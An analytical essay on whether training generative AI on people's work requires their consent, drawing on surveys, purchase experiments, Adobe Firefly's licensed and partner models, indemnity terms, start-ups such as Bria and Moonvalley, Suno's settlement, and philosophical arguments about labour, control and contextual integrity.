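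People can also have an opinion on training data without making it a priority. In a January 2026 survey of 2,010 Australians, Talbot Mills Research listed 17 possible concerns about AI. Copyright problems caused by training worried 72% of respondents, but 11 other concerns scored higher, including misinformation, crime, privacy and job losses. A buyer with those priorities might reasonably choose a more accurate or more private product over one trained on licensed data.

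Participants in the focus groups generally wanted creators to be paid by the companies that profit, not by taxpayers or directly by users, though some accepted that subscribers might end up paying part of the cost. They liked a capped fee modelled on radio licensing, but one wondered whether each creator would "get, like, one cent", given how many sources a model uses. Most of these participants would count as supporters of paid licensing in a poll, although they had not volunteered to pay more for AI themselves.

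### What creators ask for

Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that many of the 13,574 surveyed members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society did not object to AI training in itself, provided that they gave permission (91%), received fair compensation (96%) and got credit (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence, though the society has an interest in that finding because it collects fees on writers' behalf. Most members also lacked the information they would need to object, since 77% didn't know whether anyone had used their work to train AI.

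Interviews give a better idea of what permission would have to involve. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), almost all the creative workers interviewed wanted developers to ask before training on their work. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, including after they left their employer or platform. Some expected their answer to change as the technology improved. A contract signed years ago wouldn't meet these wishes, even if it mentioned AI, and retraining a model each time someone changed their mind would be very expensive.

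Artists use AI as well as supply its training data, and they may be the customers most likely to pay for a licensed product. The beginners in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) linked their willingness to use AI features to whether the artists whose work was in the training data had given permission and been paid. They wanted to see where the data came from while they worked, which a certificate on a company's website doesn't provide.

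Being credited may be worth more to creators than developers assume. In *The price of creativity*, Kantorowicz, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Nahmias (2025) ran a choice experiment that asked creative professionals from Britain and the United States, and members of the British public, to choose between copyright contracts. The right to be named as the author affected their choices more than any single economic right, such as the right to issue copies, though participants would give it up for enough money.

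The contracts covered ordinary uses of a work, so the result applies to AI only by analogy. If creators feel the same way about training, part of any licence fee has to make up for the credit that a model's output normally doesn't give. Authors may therefore want more from a developer than the going rate for reprinting a text.

### From opinions to purchases

People tend to claim more interest in ethical products than they show when they shop. Answering a survey is free, most respondents want to seem decent, and the question draws their attention to something they might not notice in a shop.

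Loakman and Lin's survey contains an example of the gap. Of its public respondents, 90% opposed training without consent, and more than half used general-purpose chatbots. Even with the smallest possible overlap between the two groups, a large share must have done both:

90% + 50% − 100% = 40%

These respondents weren't necessarily hypocrites. They had no licensed-only chatbot of similar quality to switch to, and a person can want a law changed while using what is legally available. But their disapproval wasn't strong enough to make them give up chatbots.

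In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) used real incentives to compare what people say about AI writing with what they do. They showed 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by an AI, and asked how much money and effort they would give to finish reading it. People rated the story lower when it carried the AI label, but they were willing to pay and work just as much for it, and they spent as long reading it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing.

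Labels sometimes have a larger effect. In ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement describe three studies of demand for AI-generated music. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, the three economists found that listeners are willing to pay less when they learn that AI made the music, and that pop listeners accounted for most of the drop.

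Both sets of experiments tested labels about who made a work, not about whether the developer had permission to use its training data. Some listeners may dislike AI music regardless of how the developer got its data. A company selling songs from a licensed generator would then lose those customers by disclosing that it used AI, and a certificate of consent might not win them back.

In an experiment published in 2015, the economists Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested how an ethical label affects what people buy with their own money. They varied the labels and prices of coffee in an American grocery chain. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a generic one. When the price of the more expensive coffee went up by 8%, shoppers kept buying it, but when the price of the cheaper one went up by 9%, its sales fell by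 30%.

A 10% rise in sales is worth having, but it is far smaller than the majorities in opinion polls might suggest. The difference between the two coffees also suggests that sellers can more easily charge an ethical premium to customers who already pay for quality, such as design agencies, than to those looking for the cheapest option. Many AI users are in the second group. Fineberg and colleagues found that only about four in ten generative AI users lived in a household that paid for it, and half of those who didn't pay said the main reason was that free tools were good enough.

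## What users and companies choose

Adobe's customers regularly make a choice that participants in experiments faced only hypothetically. Firefly began in 2023 as a set of Adobe's own models, which the company sold as commercially safe because they were trained on licensed data. Firefly is now also an app where subscribers can choose between Adobe's models and models from companies that make no such claim about their data.

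### How use divides inside the Firefly app

By September 2025 the app included models from Google, OpenAI, Runway and Black Forest Labs, which Adobe calls partner models. Adobe's list of partner models had grown to about 40 across all its products by November 10, 2026. That day, Adobe (2026) named ByteDance, Google, Kling, OpenAI and ElevenLabs among the companies with models in Firefly.

On Adobe's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked how customers divided their credits, the units Adobe charges for each generation, between Firefly and other companies' models. David Wadhwani, who ran Adobe's Digital Media business, said most generation still used Firefly, which he attributed to its commercial safety. He also reported "a nice uptick" in the use of other models, especially for trying out ideas and editing.

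Wadhwani gave no percentage, so Firefly's share could have been 55% or 95%. Adobe announced three months later that credit use had tripled in one quarter, but that total combines its own models with its partners'. Credits are also a poor guide to the number of pictures, since an image from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 costs 5 credits at low resolution and 80 at high resolution. The model people use most often may therefore not be the one they spend the most credits on.

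Firefly's lead may reflect its commercial safety, but it may also reflect habit, because Firefly had been part of Photoshop since 2023 and most partner models arrived in 2025. How people used the partner models is more informative. An internal mood board carries little legal risk, so a designer worried about lawsuits could try out ideas with any model and switch to Firefly for the published picture. A designer who objected to scraping would avoid the partner models at both stages. Wadhwani's description better fits a concern about lawsuits, although it is only one executive's summary.

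Some customers may not realise that they are making a choice. Creative Bloq points out that a designer could assume from the Adobe name that the company vouches for everything inside an Adobe app. Since November 2026, users of Adobe's Creative Agent, an assistant that carries out tasks in the app, have also been able to let it choose the model. Adobe attaches a label that can identify the model, but only once the picture is finished.

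Adobe says it picks partners on criteria including customer demand, feasibility and quality. It doesn't mention whether a partner had permission to use its training data, but it does require every partner to agree not to train on what Adobe's customers upload. Customers evidently want control over their own work, and Adobe thinks this important enough to write into its contracts, but this doesn't mean customers want the same control for artists they have never met.

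Companies' purchasing decisions could provide better evidence. On some business plans, administrators can decide which models each employee may use. The share of companies that switch off partner models would be a useful but imperfect measure of demand for Adobe's data policy. A company might block the Kling and ByteDance models to protect its own secrets, because using them means sending prompts and reference files to their Chinese developers.

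### Adobe's revenue in September 2026

Adobe's revenue was $6.76 billion in the quarter that ended on August 28, 2026, 13% more than a year earlier, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Adobe revenue rises 13% as its AI subscription business expands*. Products Adobe classes as "AI-first" had annualized recurring revenue of more than $650 million, up more than 150%. These figures do not prove that licensed data is profitable.

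That is about 2.4% of Adobe's total recurring revenue of $27.5 billion. The AI-first group also includes an assistant that summarises PDF documents and software for running marketing campaigns. Buyers of these products have little reason to think about stock photographs. Nordqvist cautions that the figure doesn't establish how much of Adobe's wider growth AI caused. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of licensed training data.

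Firefly's own revenue is a closer measure, but it includes what customers spend on partner models. When Google releases a popular image model, Firefly's revenue can rise because people subscribe to Adobe's app to use that model. Wadhwani described this as a deliberate strategy in September 2025, when he said each new model was an opportunity to bring people to Firefly.

In its June 2026 results, Adobe (2026) also credited new ways of introducing creators to its products with raising recurring revenue from the Firefly app and credit packs by about 50% in one quarter. It was steering more visitors to free versions they could try before paying. By September, its free creative products had more than 100 million monthly users and its products as a whole had more than a billion, an audience that a start-up with the same training data would not have had.

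The figures also give some idea of which customers were driving the growth. Adobe put Firefly's total recurring revenue above $250 million in March 2026, and by June it was approaching $300 million:

growth in total < ($300 million ÷ $250 million) − 1 = 20%

The total covers the app, the credit packs and Firefly Enterprise, which sells automated production and custom models to large companies. If the app and credit packs together grew by about 50% and the total by less than 20%, Firefly Enterprise must have grown by less than 20%. Adobe emphasises commercial safety most when selling to large companies, yet the faster growth came from subscribers who can switch between Adobe's models and its partners'. One quarter is weak evidence, because large contracts arrive irregularly.

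Constellation Research's *Adobe reports solid Q3, tops 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) quotes Anil Chakravarthy, who became Adobe's chief executive on December 1, on the company's strategy. He wants to give customers a choice of models and "intelligent routing to use the best models for their needs". This strategy doesn't depend on customers preferring licensed data, and Adobe earns money whichever model they use.

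In March 2026, Adobe told investors that sales from the stock library it used to train Firefly, worth about $450 million a year, were falling faster than it had planned. Shantanu Narayen, then chief executive, said customers still like to start projects with existing content, but increasingly use AI-generated content for this. Because a contributor's Firefly bonus depends partly on how often customers license their pictures, falling sales could reduce the bonus as well as the contributor's royalties, unless Adobe puts more money into the bonus.

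### Custom models and Disney

Partner models are other companies' products, trained on data those companies chose, so their growth is evidence of demand for alternatives to Adobe's technology. Custom models are Firefly models that Adobe trains further on a client's material, such as product photographs or film characters, for that client's use. Adobe counted more than 2,500 custom models by March 2026, which is evidence of demand for its own technology.

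Adobe gave investors one example in December 2025, with rounded numbers. A media company was already spending about $10 million a year on Adobe's creative products. After six months of talks, it agreed to pay about $7 million more for automated production and Firefly Foundry, Adobe's most thorough form of customisation. Adobe trained the models within two or three months. Media companies use Foundry to generate the characters, sets and props of a particular film or series, which a general-purpose model can't reliably do.

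The buyer in this example, which Adobe did not name, wanted a model trained on its own franchise. The licensed data used to train the original model may have reassured the buyer's lawyers, but paying to add its own characters doesn't necessarily mean it was paying for the consent of the photographers whose pictures were in that data.

Disney is the best-known company to work with Adobe on custom models. Walt Disney Imagineering, the division that designs its theme parks, was an early Foundry customer. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over pictures of their characters. But in December 2025, Disney announced a plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI had not limited Sora's training to licensed video. Disney was willing to work with such a developer if it could set the terms for its own characters.

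In September 2025, Adobe listed important corporate deals in its creative business, with customers including Disney, FedEx, Volkswagen and Meta. Meta had used pirate libraries to train its own language models. This gives some reason for caution, because a company can buy creative software from a seller that advertises licensed data without applying the same standard to its own products.

### How an indemnity works

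When companies call an AI product commercially safe, they usually mean that it comes with an indemnity, the seller's promise to cover a customer's legal costs if the product's output leads to a copyright claim. For example, if an advertising agency generates a picture of a lighthouse for a client and an illustrator sues the agency for copying hers, the seller would cover the agency's legal costs.

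1. The agency tells the seller about the claim promptly and hands over control of the defence.
2. The seller checks that its terms cover the agency's plan, the model and the way the agency used it.
3. If they do, the seller's lawyers fight the claim or settle it.
4. The seller pays the lawyers and any damages or settlement, sometimes up to a limit.
5. The agency normally has to stop using the picture, and pays for replacing the campaign itself.

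Terms vary, but most sellers refuse to pay when the customer contributed to the alleged infringement. An agency that asks for Mickey Mouse by name has probably lost its protection, because it knew or should have known that the result might infringe. Sellers also commonly exclude customers who upload reference pictures they have no right to use, switch off safety filters, or keep publishing a picture after the seller tells them to stop. The protection may not cover changes the customer makes afterwards or the use of a generated picture as a trademark. Free plans and test versions often have no protection.

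Sellers of licensed models, including Adobe, Getty and Bria, offer indemnities to business customers. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also introduced them in the autumn of 2023, and Anthropic followed at the start of 2024, although none of the four had permission for all of its training data. Google promised to defend customers against both claims about what they generate and claims about how Google trained the model.

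Adobe now promises to pay for some partner models too. Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026) sets out supplemental coverage that took effect on May 8, 2026:

| Model used in an Adobe app | Does Adobe's claim about licensed data apply? | Does Adobe offer to cover copyright claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe's own Firefly models | Yes | Yes, on qualifying plans |
| Image and video models from Google and OpenAI | No | Yes, on certain business licences |
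| Test or preview versions of those models | No | No |
| Models from ByteDance, Kling, Runway, Luma and others | No | No |

Adobe's indemnity for Firefly excludes models that Adobe did not train. Supplemental coverage restores protection only for the Google and OpenAI models, and only for customers whose licences qualify. An agency could therefore have protection for a still picture from Google's model but none for a video made from it with Kling in the same project. Companies might miss this because Adobe's help page tells them that their enterprise agreement covers their use of partner models, which might sound like an indemnity.

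### Whether a promise to pay can replace permission

Adobe's supplemental coverage suggests that a buyer who wants only legal safety doesn't need a model trained on consented data. Adobe has agreed to bear the risk for models from Google and OpenAI, which trained on scraped material, and it presumably expects the plans to remain profitable. It may also recover some costs from the two companies, if they give Adobe the kind of promise they give other business customers. Adobe doesn't cover every partner, and it probably chose these two partly because they can afford to pay.

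Customers have also had little to fear from training lawsuits so far. Writers sued Anthropic in Bartz, and record companies sued Suno and Udio, but neither group sued the people who used those companies' products. Customers didn't copy anything to train the models, so their main risk is publishing something too similar to an existing work.

Licensed training data reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A model trained on openly licensed photographs can still draw SpongeBob, and two illustrators can independently produce similar lighthouses. As Creative Bloq observes, licensing settles whether Adobe was allowed to use the training pictures. A court would still have to decide separately whether one picture copies another.

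For a buyer with no ethical preference, the value of licensed data depends on how much of the potential loss an indemnity leaves uncovered:

value of licensed data = (chance of a claim with a scraped model − chance with a licensed model) × uncovered loss

This example uses invented numbers to show how much an indemnity can change the calculation. Suppose one campaign in 1,000 made with a scraped model leads to a claim, and a licensed model halves that rate. Suppose an average claim costs $2 million in legal fees and damages, plus $500,000 to replace the campaign.

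| | Expected loss per campaign, scraped model | Expected loss, licensed model | Value of licensed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Indemnity covers fees and damages | $500 | $250 | $250 |

The indemnity removes four fifths of the legal reason to pay extra for licensed data. The remaining fifth comes from the cost of withdrawing a campaign, which the seller doesn't cover. A film studio would have more at stake than an advertiser, because it can't easily replace a character after the film comes out. The studio might reasonably pay a lot for a model that is less likely to cause a claim.

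An indemnity's value also depends on the seller's ability to pay. A start-up's indemnity could become worthless if the company went bankrupt, perhaps because of the same lawsuits that led the customer to need it. Many freelancers use cheap plans that include no indemnity. A licensed model may be their only protection, though they would still have to pay their own lawyer if somebody sued.

The inference therefore mostly holds for large companies that buy from large developers, read the exclusions, and can afford to replace a picture. It is much weaker for small customers and for work that is hard to withdraw. Adobe's customers appear to care about legal risk. On the September 2025 call, Wadhwani said Adobe's general counsel was helping to explain commercial safety to them, and that the subject was getting a lot of attention. But a better contract can satisfy a buyer with that concern without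 any change in how the developer treats artists.

### Moonvalley, Bria and Getty

Start-ups that sell licensed models should provide a clearer test of demand, because they can't sell the models through an established product like Photoshop. Investors thought there was a market. Bria raised $40 million in March 2025, and Moonvalley, which makes the video model Marey, raised $84 million that July.

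Moonvalley aimed Marey at filmmakers, who have strong reasons to avoid both legal disputes and arguments with colleagues about AI. It promoted the model's licensed training footage, but also the detailed control Marey gave users over camera movement and action, which a director might want regardless of how a model was trained. In June 2026 Moonvalley joined Reka, another AI developer, to work on physical AI (AI for robots and other machines that act in the world). It is unclear what happened to Marey after that.

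Moonvalley's move to robotics is some evidence that licensed video was a difficult business, but not necessarily that filmmakers don't care about consent. Video models are expensive to train, and Moonvalley was competing with Google and ByteDance, which have far more computing power. Robotics may have looked like a better opportunity for people who knew how to model movement. Sales figures for Marey, or a survey of studios that tried it and chose something else, would help separate these explanations.

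In March 2026, Narayen told investors he didn't see how small companies that make a single kind of media model could survive, because "people aren't interested in just the model, they're interested in the workflow". Adobe sells the workflow, so he had an interest in saying so. But many models trained on scraped data also lack a workflow, and if he is right, a licensed model could fail for reasons unrelated to its data.

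Bria has partly avoided this problem by selling to companies that build image generation into their own products. Its customers get a model they can adapt, an indemnity and a documented source of data, though some may want only one of these. Bria's images score well behind the leaders' in blind tests, so customers who chose it must have valued something besides the most attractive picture. Of these three companies, Bria provides the best evidence that the data policy has commercial value, but its customers may be worried about legal claims rather than convinced that artists should be asked for consent.

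Getty already licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, who are used to paying for rights. It can offer its image generator to the same customers under similar contracts. They may buy it because they trust Getty, dislike changing suppliers, or want the legal protection that comes with it. Getty's accounts don't list the generator's revenue separately, so outsiders can't tell whether it has attracted new customers.

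Several explanations fit each of these cases:

| Case | Evidence that consent mattered | Legal risk | Quality or features | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | Adobe advertises its data, but users also choose partner models | Adobe cites commercial safety as the reason for Firefly's lead | Partner models rising for ideas and editing | Built into Photoshop; over 100 million free users |
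| Disney and Adobe | Disney defends its own characters | A strong concern | A model that knows its franchises | Disney was already an Adobe customer |
| Moonvalley's Marey | Filmmakers were the intended buyers | Part of the pitch | Detailed control of shots | A weakness |
| Bria | Customers accept lower scores in blind tests | Offers an indemnity | Easy to adapt | Other companies' products |
| Getty | Unknown | Offers an indemnity | Unknown | Existing photo customers |

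### Suno's change of position

Suno became the leading music generator by training on scraped data. In August 2024 it told a court that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings and that this was fair use. In November 2025 it raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, with annual revenue of about $200 million. Days later it settled with Warner and agreed to move to licensed models.

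Suno therefore attracted its users and investors while openly defending scraping. Some users may not have known about the scraping or may have disliked it, but too few stayed away to stop the company from growing. The change came when Suno settled a lawsuit, not after it lost customers to a licensed rival, as one would expect if consumer demand had been the main reason.

Licences also brought commercial benefits. A settled dispute is easier to explain to future investors, and an agreement with a label lets a company offer features based on real artists' voices, if those artists agree. Suno may have wanted these benefits even without pressure from the courts. The order of events makes the lawsuit the most convincing explanation, but it doesn't rule out commercial motives.

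The success of Suno's v6 models also won't establish whether its users wanted models trained on licensed music. Suno is retiring its older models, so subscribers who stay will have no unlicensed alternative. The new models also rank at the top of blind tests for songs with vocals, which means few users have had to accept worse music to use a licensed model. Subscriptions could rise because the songs are better, or fall because of any new restrictions that came with the licences.

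Suno's case suggests that a lawsuit can change practice more widely than ethical shoppers have. One settlement committed the company to moving all its users to licensed models, including those who had never thought about training data. Fairly Trained's certificates, by contrast, have mostly gone to companies that already used permitted material.

### The assistants people already use

Language models are the largest example of people using a product despite how its developer got the data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Most people say in polls that developers should ask before training on someone's work, and many ChatGPT users probably agree.

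Like the respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey, they have no licensed-only assistant of similar quality to switch to, so their use of ChatGPT isn't a fair test of how much they value consent. It doesn't show whether they would switch if one existed and cost a dollar more.

Apertus, which respects opt-outs, is perhaps the nearest alternative for people who want to avoid some unwanted use of others' work. Its four million downloads can't be compared with ChatGPT's weekly users, since one download can serve thousands of people or nobody. If fewer people use Apertus, that may again reflect its weaker performance more than indifference to its data policy.

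Adobe faces the same lack of alternatives when it buys language models for its own software, which now relies on models trained on scraped text. According to Adobe, the test version of an assistant in InDesign, its page-layout program, uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of the same OpenAI models writes image descriptions for blind readers. Adobe could train Firefly on permitted pictures because it already owned a stock library. It has no comparable library of text, so it buys from companies that didn't limit themselves to permitted data.

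## Whether training on a person's work requires their consent

People who think training requires consent believe that a developer who trains on a work without its creator's agreement wrongs that creator, even where the law allows it. Breaking a promise to a friend is similar, because it is usually legal but still wrongs the friend. People who hold this view rely on at least four grounds, which don't all support the same remedy.

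### Control over one's work and likeness

*The Author Is Sovereign* (Fitas 2025) defends the broadest version of the consent requirement. Fitas argues that developers must ask before training on a work, because authors have authority over every reuse of their work and training is a reuse. Fitas accepts no fair use exceptions by default, even for governments and universities. The claim that authors have authority over every reuse is too strong, because it would let a novelist forbid a hostile critic from quoting the novel.

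Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, gives a narrower version based on Kant. On this view, a creative work expresses its maker's values and sense of self. Someone who uses it for their own ends without asking ignores what the maker wants, and so treats them merely as a means. This is disrespectful even if the maker loses nothing. Goetze quotes the artist Karla Ortiz, who said of her scraped work, "It feels like my identity."

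The Kantian argument is most convincing for a person's voice or face. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks. A model trained on the recordings could make the same voice endorse a politician. The actor would have a serious complaint even if the audiobook company owned the recordings and had paid well for them. The writer of a washing machine manual has put much less of themselves into the text, so their claim is weaker.

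### The fruits of labour

Goetze's central argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. When they work on material that is free for anyone to use, such as language or old stories, their labour becomes part of the result.
3. They therefore own the result.
4. Anyone who takes it without permission to make something else wrongs them.

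Goetze thinks that hard work alone doesn't entitle a developer to a model built from scraped pictures, just as it doesn't entitle a thief to a cake baked with a farmer's stolen grain.

Philosophers have long disputed the second and third steps. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea now owns the sea or has just wasted the juice. Goetze sets that dispute aside. The fourth step is the bigger problem here, because owning something doesn't settle which uses the owner may forbid. A homeowner can't stop a passer-by from sketching the house. Taken literally, the fourth step would also bar artists from learning from each other's work, which Goetze considers unacceptable. The labour argument gives creators a good claim to some reward, but they need a further argument to show that they may forbid training.

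### A product that competes with its sources

The blog post *why training ai cant be ip theft* (2025) describes and rejects a third argument, that a company uses people's work without consent or payment, owns the resulting product, and then competes with those same people. Goetze supports the argument with John Rawls's theory of justice, under which inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. Image generators take opportunities from artists, many of whom already earn little, while large technology companies gain.

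In one well-known case, Stable Diffusion users found that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, to a prompt produced better fantasy scenes. He and other artists reported less demand for their paid work. Stability AI disabled the use of his name only after he objected in public.

Competition alone doesn't wrong anyone. Booking websites put many travel agents out of work, and few people think the websites needed the agents' permission. The artists' case does differ, because the developer used their work to build the competitor. But consent is a poor remedy for lost income. Suno trained its v6 models without any music from Universal or Sony, and those labels' musicians still have to compete with the models. Goetze argues that royalties wouldn't end the unfairness either, because generators work so much faster than people. The competition argument therefore supports protecting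 the income of everyone a model displaces, but it supports a right of refusal only for people who object to helping build their own replacement.

### Use outside the setting in which people shared the work

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that have to fit: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer. A patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor. If the doctor passes it to the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms are wrong.

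Goetze applies this idea to art. Artists post pictures knowing that other people will look at them, learn from them and borrow ideas. That understanding doesn't extend to a company that collects billions of pictures to build an image generator, so Goetze concludes that the company needs explicit consent. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* adds that people who posted work before they knew about generative AI could not have agreed, even tacitly, to its use in training.

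Artists have detailed rules about copying. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), queer artists compared scraping to tracing another fan artist's drawing without permission or credit. Their communities generally condemn tracing, but an artist who posts a base template probably expects others to trace it, so whether tracing is acceptable depends on why the artist shared the drawing rather than on whether it was public.

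This is the best of the four arguments for requiring consent, because it explains how an artist can happily let students copy a picture and still object to a developer using it. But the lack of an established norm doesn't show that a new use is wrong. Search engines copied much of the web without asking, and most site owners came to welcome it. Goetze cites Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who argue that people should generally not take information from others without permission, since secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if it does some good. Private notes are a weak comparison for a public blog, though. Perault (2026) defends the opposite default in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Perault argues that people who can lawfully access information should be free to analyse and build on it.

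Expectations also change. Anyone who posts a drawing in late 2026 can guess that a developer may scrape it. If norms followed expectations, companies could make scraping acceptable by doing it for long enough. Nissenbaum avoids this result by also considering whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. A fan art community exists partly so that people will share their drawings, so if scraping leads artists to stop posting, that counts against scraping, however familiar it has become.

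### People also learn without asking

A novelist learns from hundreds of other people's novels without asking their authors for permission. Defenders of scraping say that if this is acceptable, a developer should be free to train a model on the same books.

James McIntyre has proposed two arguments for why training a model on someone's work might require consent when reading it does not. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) summarises and criticises them. The first supposes that creators have strong rights over their work, similar to patents. A human reader's freedom of thought would normally outweigh those rights, but a model has no such freedom. McIntyre doubts that creators have rights this strong, so he prefers a comparison with art galleries. Just as a gallery may ban cameras but let visitors look and remember, a website may ban AI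 crawlers but let people read.

Bozenhard objects that McIntyre's second answer protects the website's owner, who often didn't create the work. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. An artist who leaves Instagram in protest may lose most of their audience.

Bozenhard's own answer is that people bear "inspirational responsibility" for how they use others' work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey*, or ask a plagiarist for an explanation, but they can't hold a model responsible in the same way. One objection is that people chose the model's training data and can explain their choice. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may be spread across too many people. This reply isn't convincing, because the public regularly holds companies responsible for decisions that many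 employees made together. Bozenhard also leaves open what right creators would gain.

The gallery comparison is more useful because it concerns what the company does rather than what happens inside the model. A visitor needs no permission to walk through a village garden that is open to the public, but a tour operator who plans to bring 10,000 people a day ought to ask. The argument from human learning refutes the view that all learning from a work requires permission, but it doesn't show that a company may do at enormous scale whatever one reader may do.

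### A tiny contribution, and nothing taken

One person's work makes up a minute part of a large model's training data. A typical novel has about 93,300 tokens, and the practical supply of public internet text is around 15 trillion:

93,300 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 161 million

If a developer divided $1 billion equally among all those tokens, the novelist would get about $6. The novelist also still has the novel.

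Small contributions add up. A thief who took one cent from each of 161 million bank accounts would have $1.6 million, even if no customer noticed. An act can also wrong people without depriving them of anything. Someone who uses a neighbour's swimming pool while the neighbour is on holiday should have asked first, even if they leave it exactly as it was.

The size of a contribution matters more for payment than for permission. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a start-up, Musical AI, that raised $4.5 million to calculate how much each input contributes to a model's output. If its method works, it could help divide royalties, but it couldn't show whether a musician was willing to take part.

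The reply is convincing when the work is an old forum comment about fixing a printer. Its author loses nothing and no output will imitate them, so any wrong is slight and a modest public benefit could outweigh it. The reply is much less convincing for Rutkowski, whose name changed what the model produced, or for a singer whose voice a model can reproduce.

### Whether refusals could block a shared benefit

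A person who refuses consent withdraws only their own work, and the developer can train on the rest. Few people who want consent are asking for a rule that lets any one contributor stop a model, which would be absurd when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Fan and colleagues' experiments with opted-out websites suggest that a language model loses little when developers respect opt-outs.

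People who never answer are the bigger obstacle. A developer who needs everyone's permission loses all the text whose authors it can't find, including most hobby blogs. The benefit argument therefore has some force against requiring permission in advance for scattered web text, but almost none against respecting a refusal.

Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) warns that broader control over training would favour companies that already hold a lot of material. Its example is the Ross case, in which Ross first tried to license Westlaw's summaries and Westlaw's owner refused because Ross was a competitor. Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, replies that nobody expects engineers or chip makers to give up their pay so that more AI companies can compete, and that authors are just as entitled to negotiate. That is a good answer for publishers and record labels, but it is less helpful for a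 blogger whom developers can't find and so can't negotiate with.

US rules for medical research offer a compromise by letting an ethics board waive consent if a study carries minimal risk and researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. A non-profit model trained on old web pages might meet a comparable standard, but an image generator that competes with illustrators surely poses more than minimal risk to them.

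*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes asking a representative group instead of each individual. In one hypothetical case, a data protection authority selects an assembly of people whose uploaded pictures could train a model. Companies explain their methods and intended uses, members ask questions, and the assembly decides what terms it would accept. A company that wanted to go beyond those terms would need a new assembly. Members would understand the decision far better than someone who clicks "accept", but the result would bind people who would have refused. This makes it closer to legislation than to consent, so it would work best alongside an individual opt-out.

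### Payment, taxation or open release

A government could let developers train freely and make them pay. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, ask whether creators will share in the value their work creates. They propose a new right called a "learnright", and also discuss levies and compulsory licences, under which an owner can't refuse but must be paid. Developers could also release their models for anyone to use, so that the public gets something back. How far these measures help depends on the complaint:

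| Complaint | Payment or a tax-funded scheme | Open release of the model | The creator's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over work or likeness | Doesn't restore control | Makes it worse, because anyone can run the model | Meets it |
| Unrewarded labour | Meets it if the payment is fair | Provides a free tool but no income | Lets the creator negotiate |
| Competition from the model | Helps if it replaces lost income | Increases the competition | Helps little, since developers can use others' work |
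| Use outside the original setting | Doesn't meet it | May suit communities that share freely | Meets it |

Payment without consent is a serious alternative for people whose main complaint is lost income. A tax-funded scheme could do better than licensing, because it could also help illustrators who lost clients to AI even though no developer used their work. But payment without consent fails people who would refuse at any price. A singer who doesn't want a model to imitate her voice gains little from a cheque, and if the model were released openly, strangers could imitate her voice with no company able to stop them.

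Consent seems most clearly required when a model can imitate an identifiable person, or when people shared their work under rules that training would break. A developer has a reasonable case for training on anonymous, scattered text without individual permission if it respects refusals and the public shares in the benefit.

### What valid consent would need

Pistilli and Trevelin start from medical ethics, where consent is valid only if the patient understands what will happen, agrees voluntarily and is capable of deciding. European data protection law also requires that people be able to withdraw consent. For training data, it also matters whether the right person agreed.

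Pistilli and Trevelin argue that people cannot give informed consent to training because nobody can foresee everything a model will produce. This standard seems too strict. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing exactly how it will go, as long as the surgeon explains the main risks. Similarly, a developer could tell a musician what kind of model it is building, whether the model will imitate voices, who may use it and for how long.

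In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose asking for more specific consent each time someone uses the model. They work at Sony AI, whose parent company also owns a major record label. Under their system, artists record their conditions in a registry, and software checks each request against it. The musician Grimes, for example, lets people use her voice with their original songs. If a user asks for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice, the software rejects the request, because Grimes's permission doesn't cover other people's songs and the registry has no entry for the Adele song.

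This gives artists more control than a single yes or no, and they could change their minds later. But the software can check only requests that name a person or work. If a user asks for a sad piano ballad, the software has nobody to look up, even though recordings by thousands of pianists may have shaped the result.

People who would lose their job or audience by refusing to let their work be used for training can technically refuse, but they don't have much of a choice. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data if they knew about the training and had a choice. One of them, Sabrina, could keep her work out of AI only by withdrawing it altogether. The makers of the *FicSim* (2025) data set gave fan fiction authors a much better choice. They wrote to each author individually, explained the project, invited questions and let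 authors withdraw at any time, and those who said no lost nothing.

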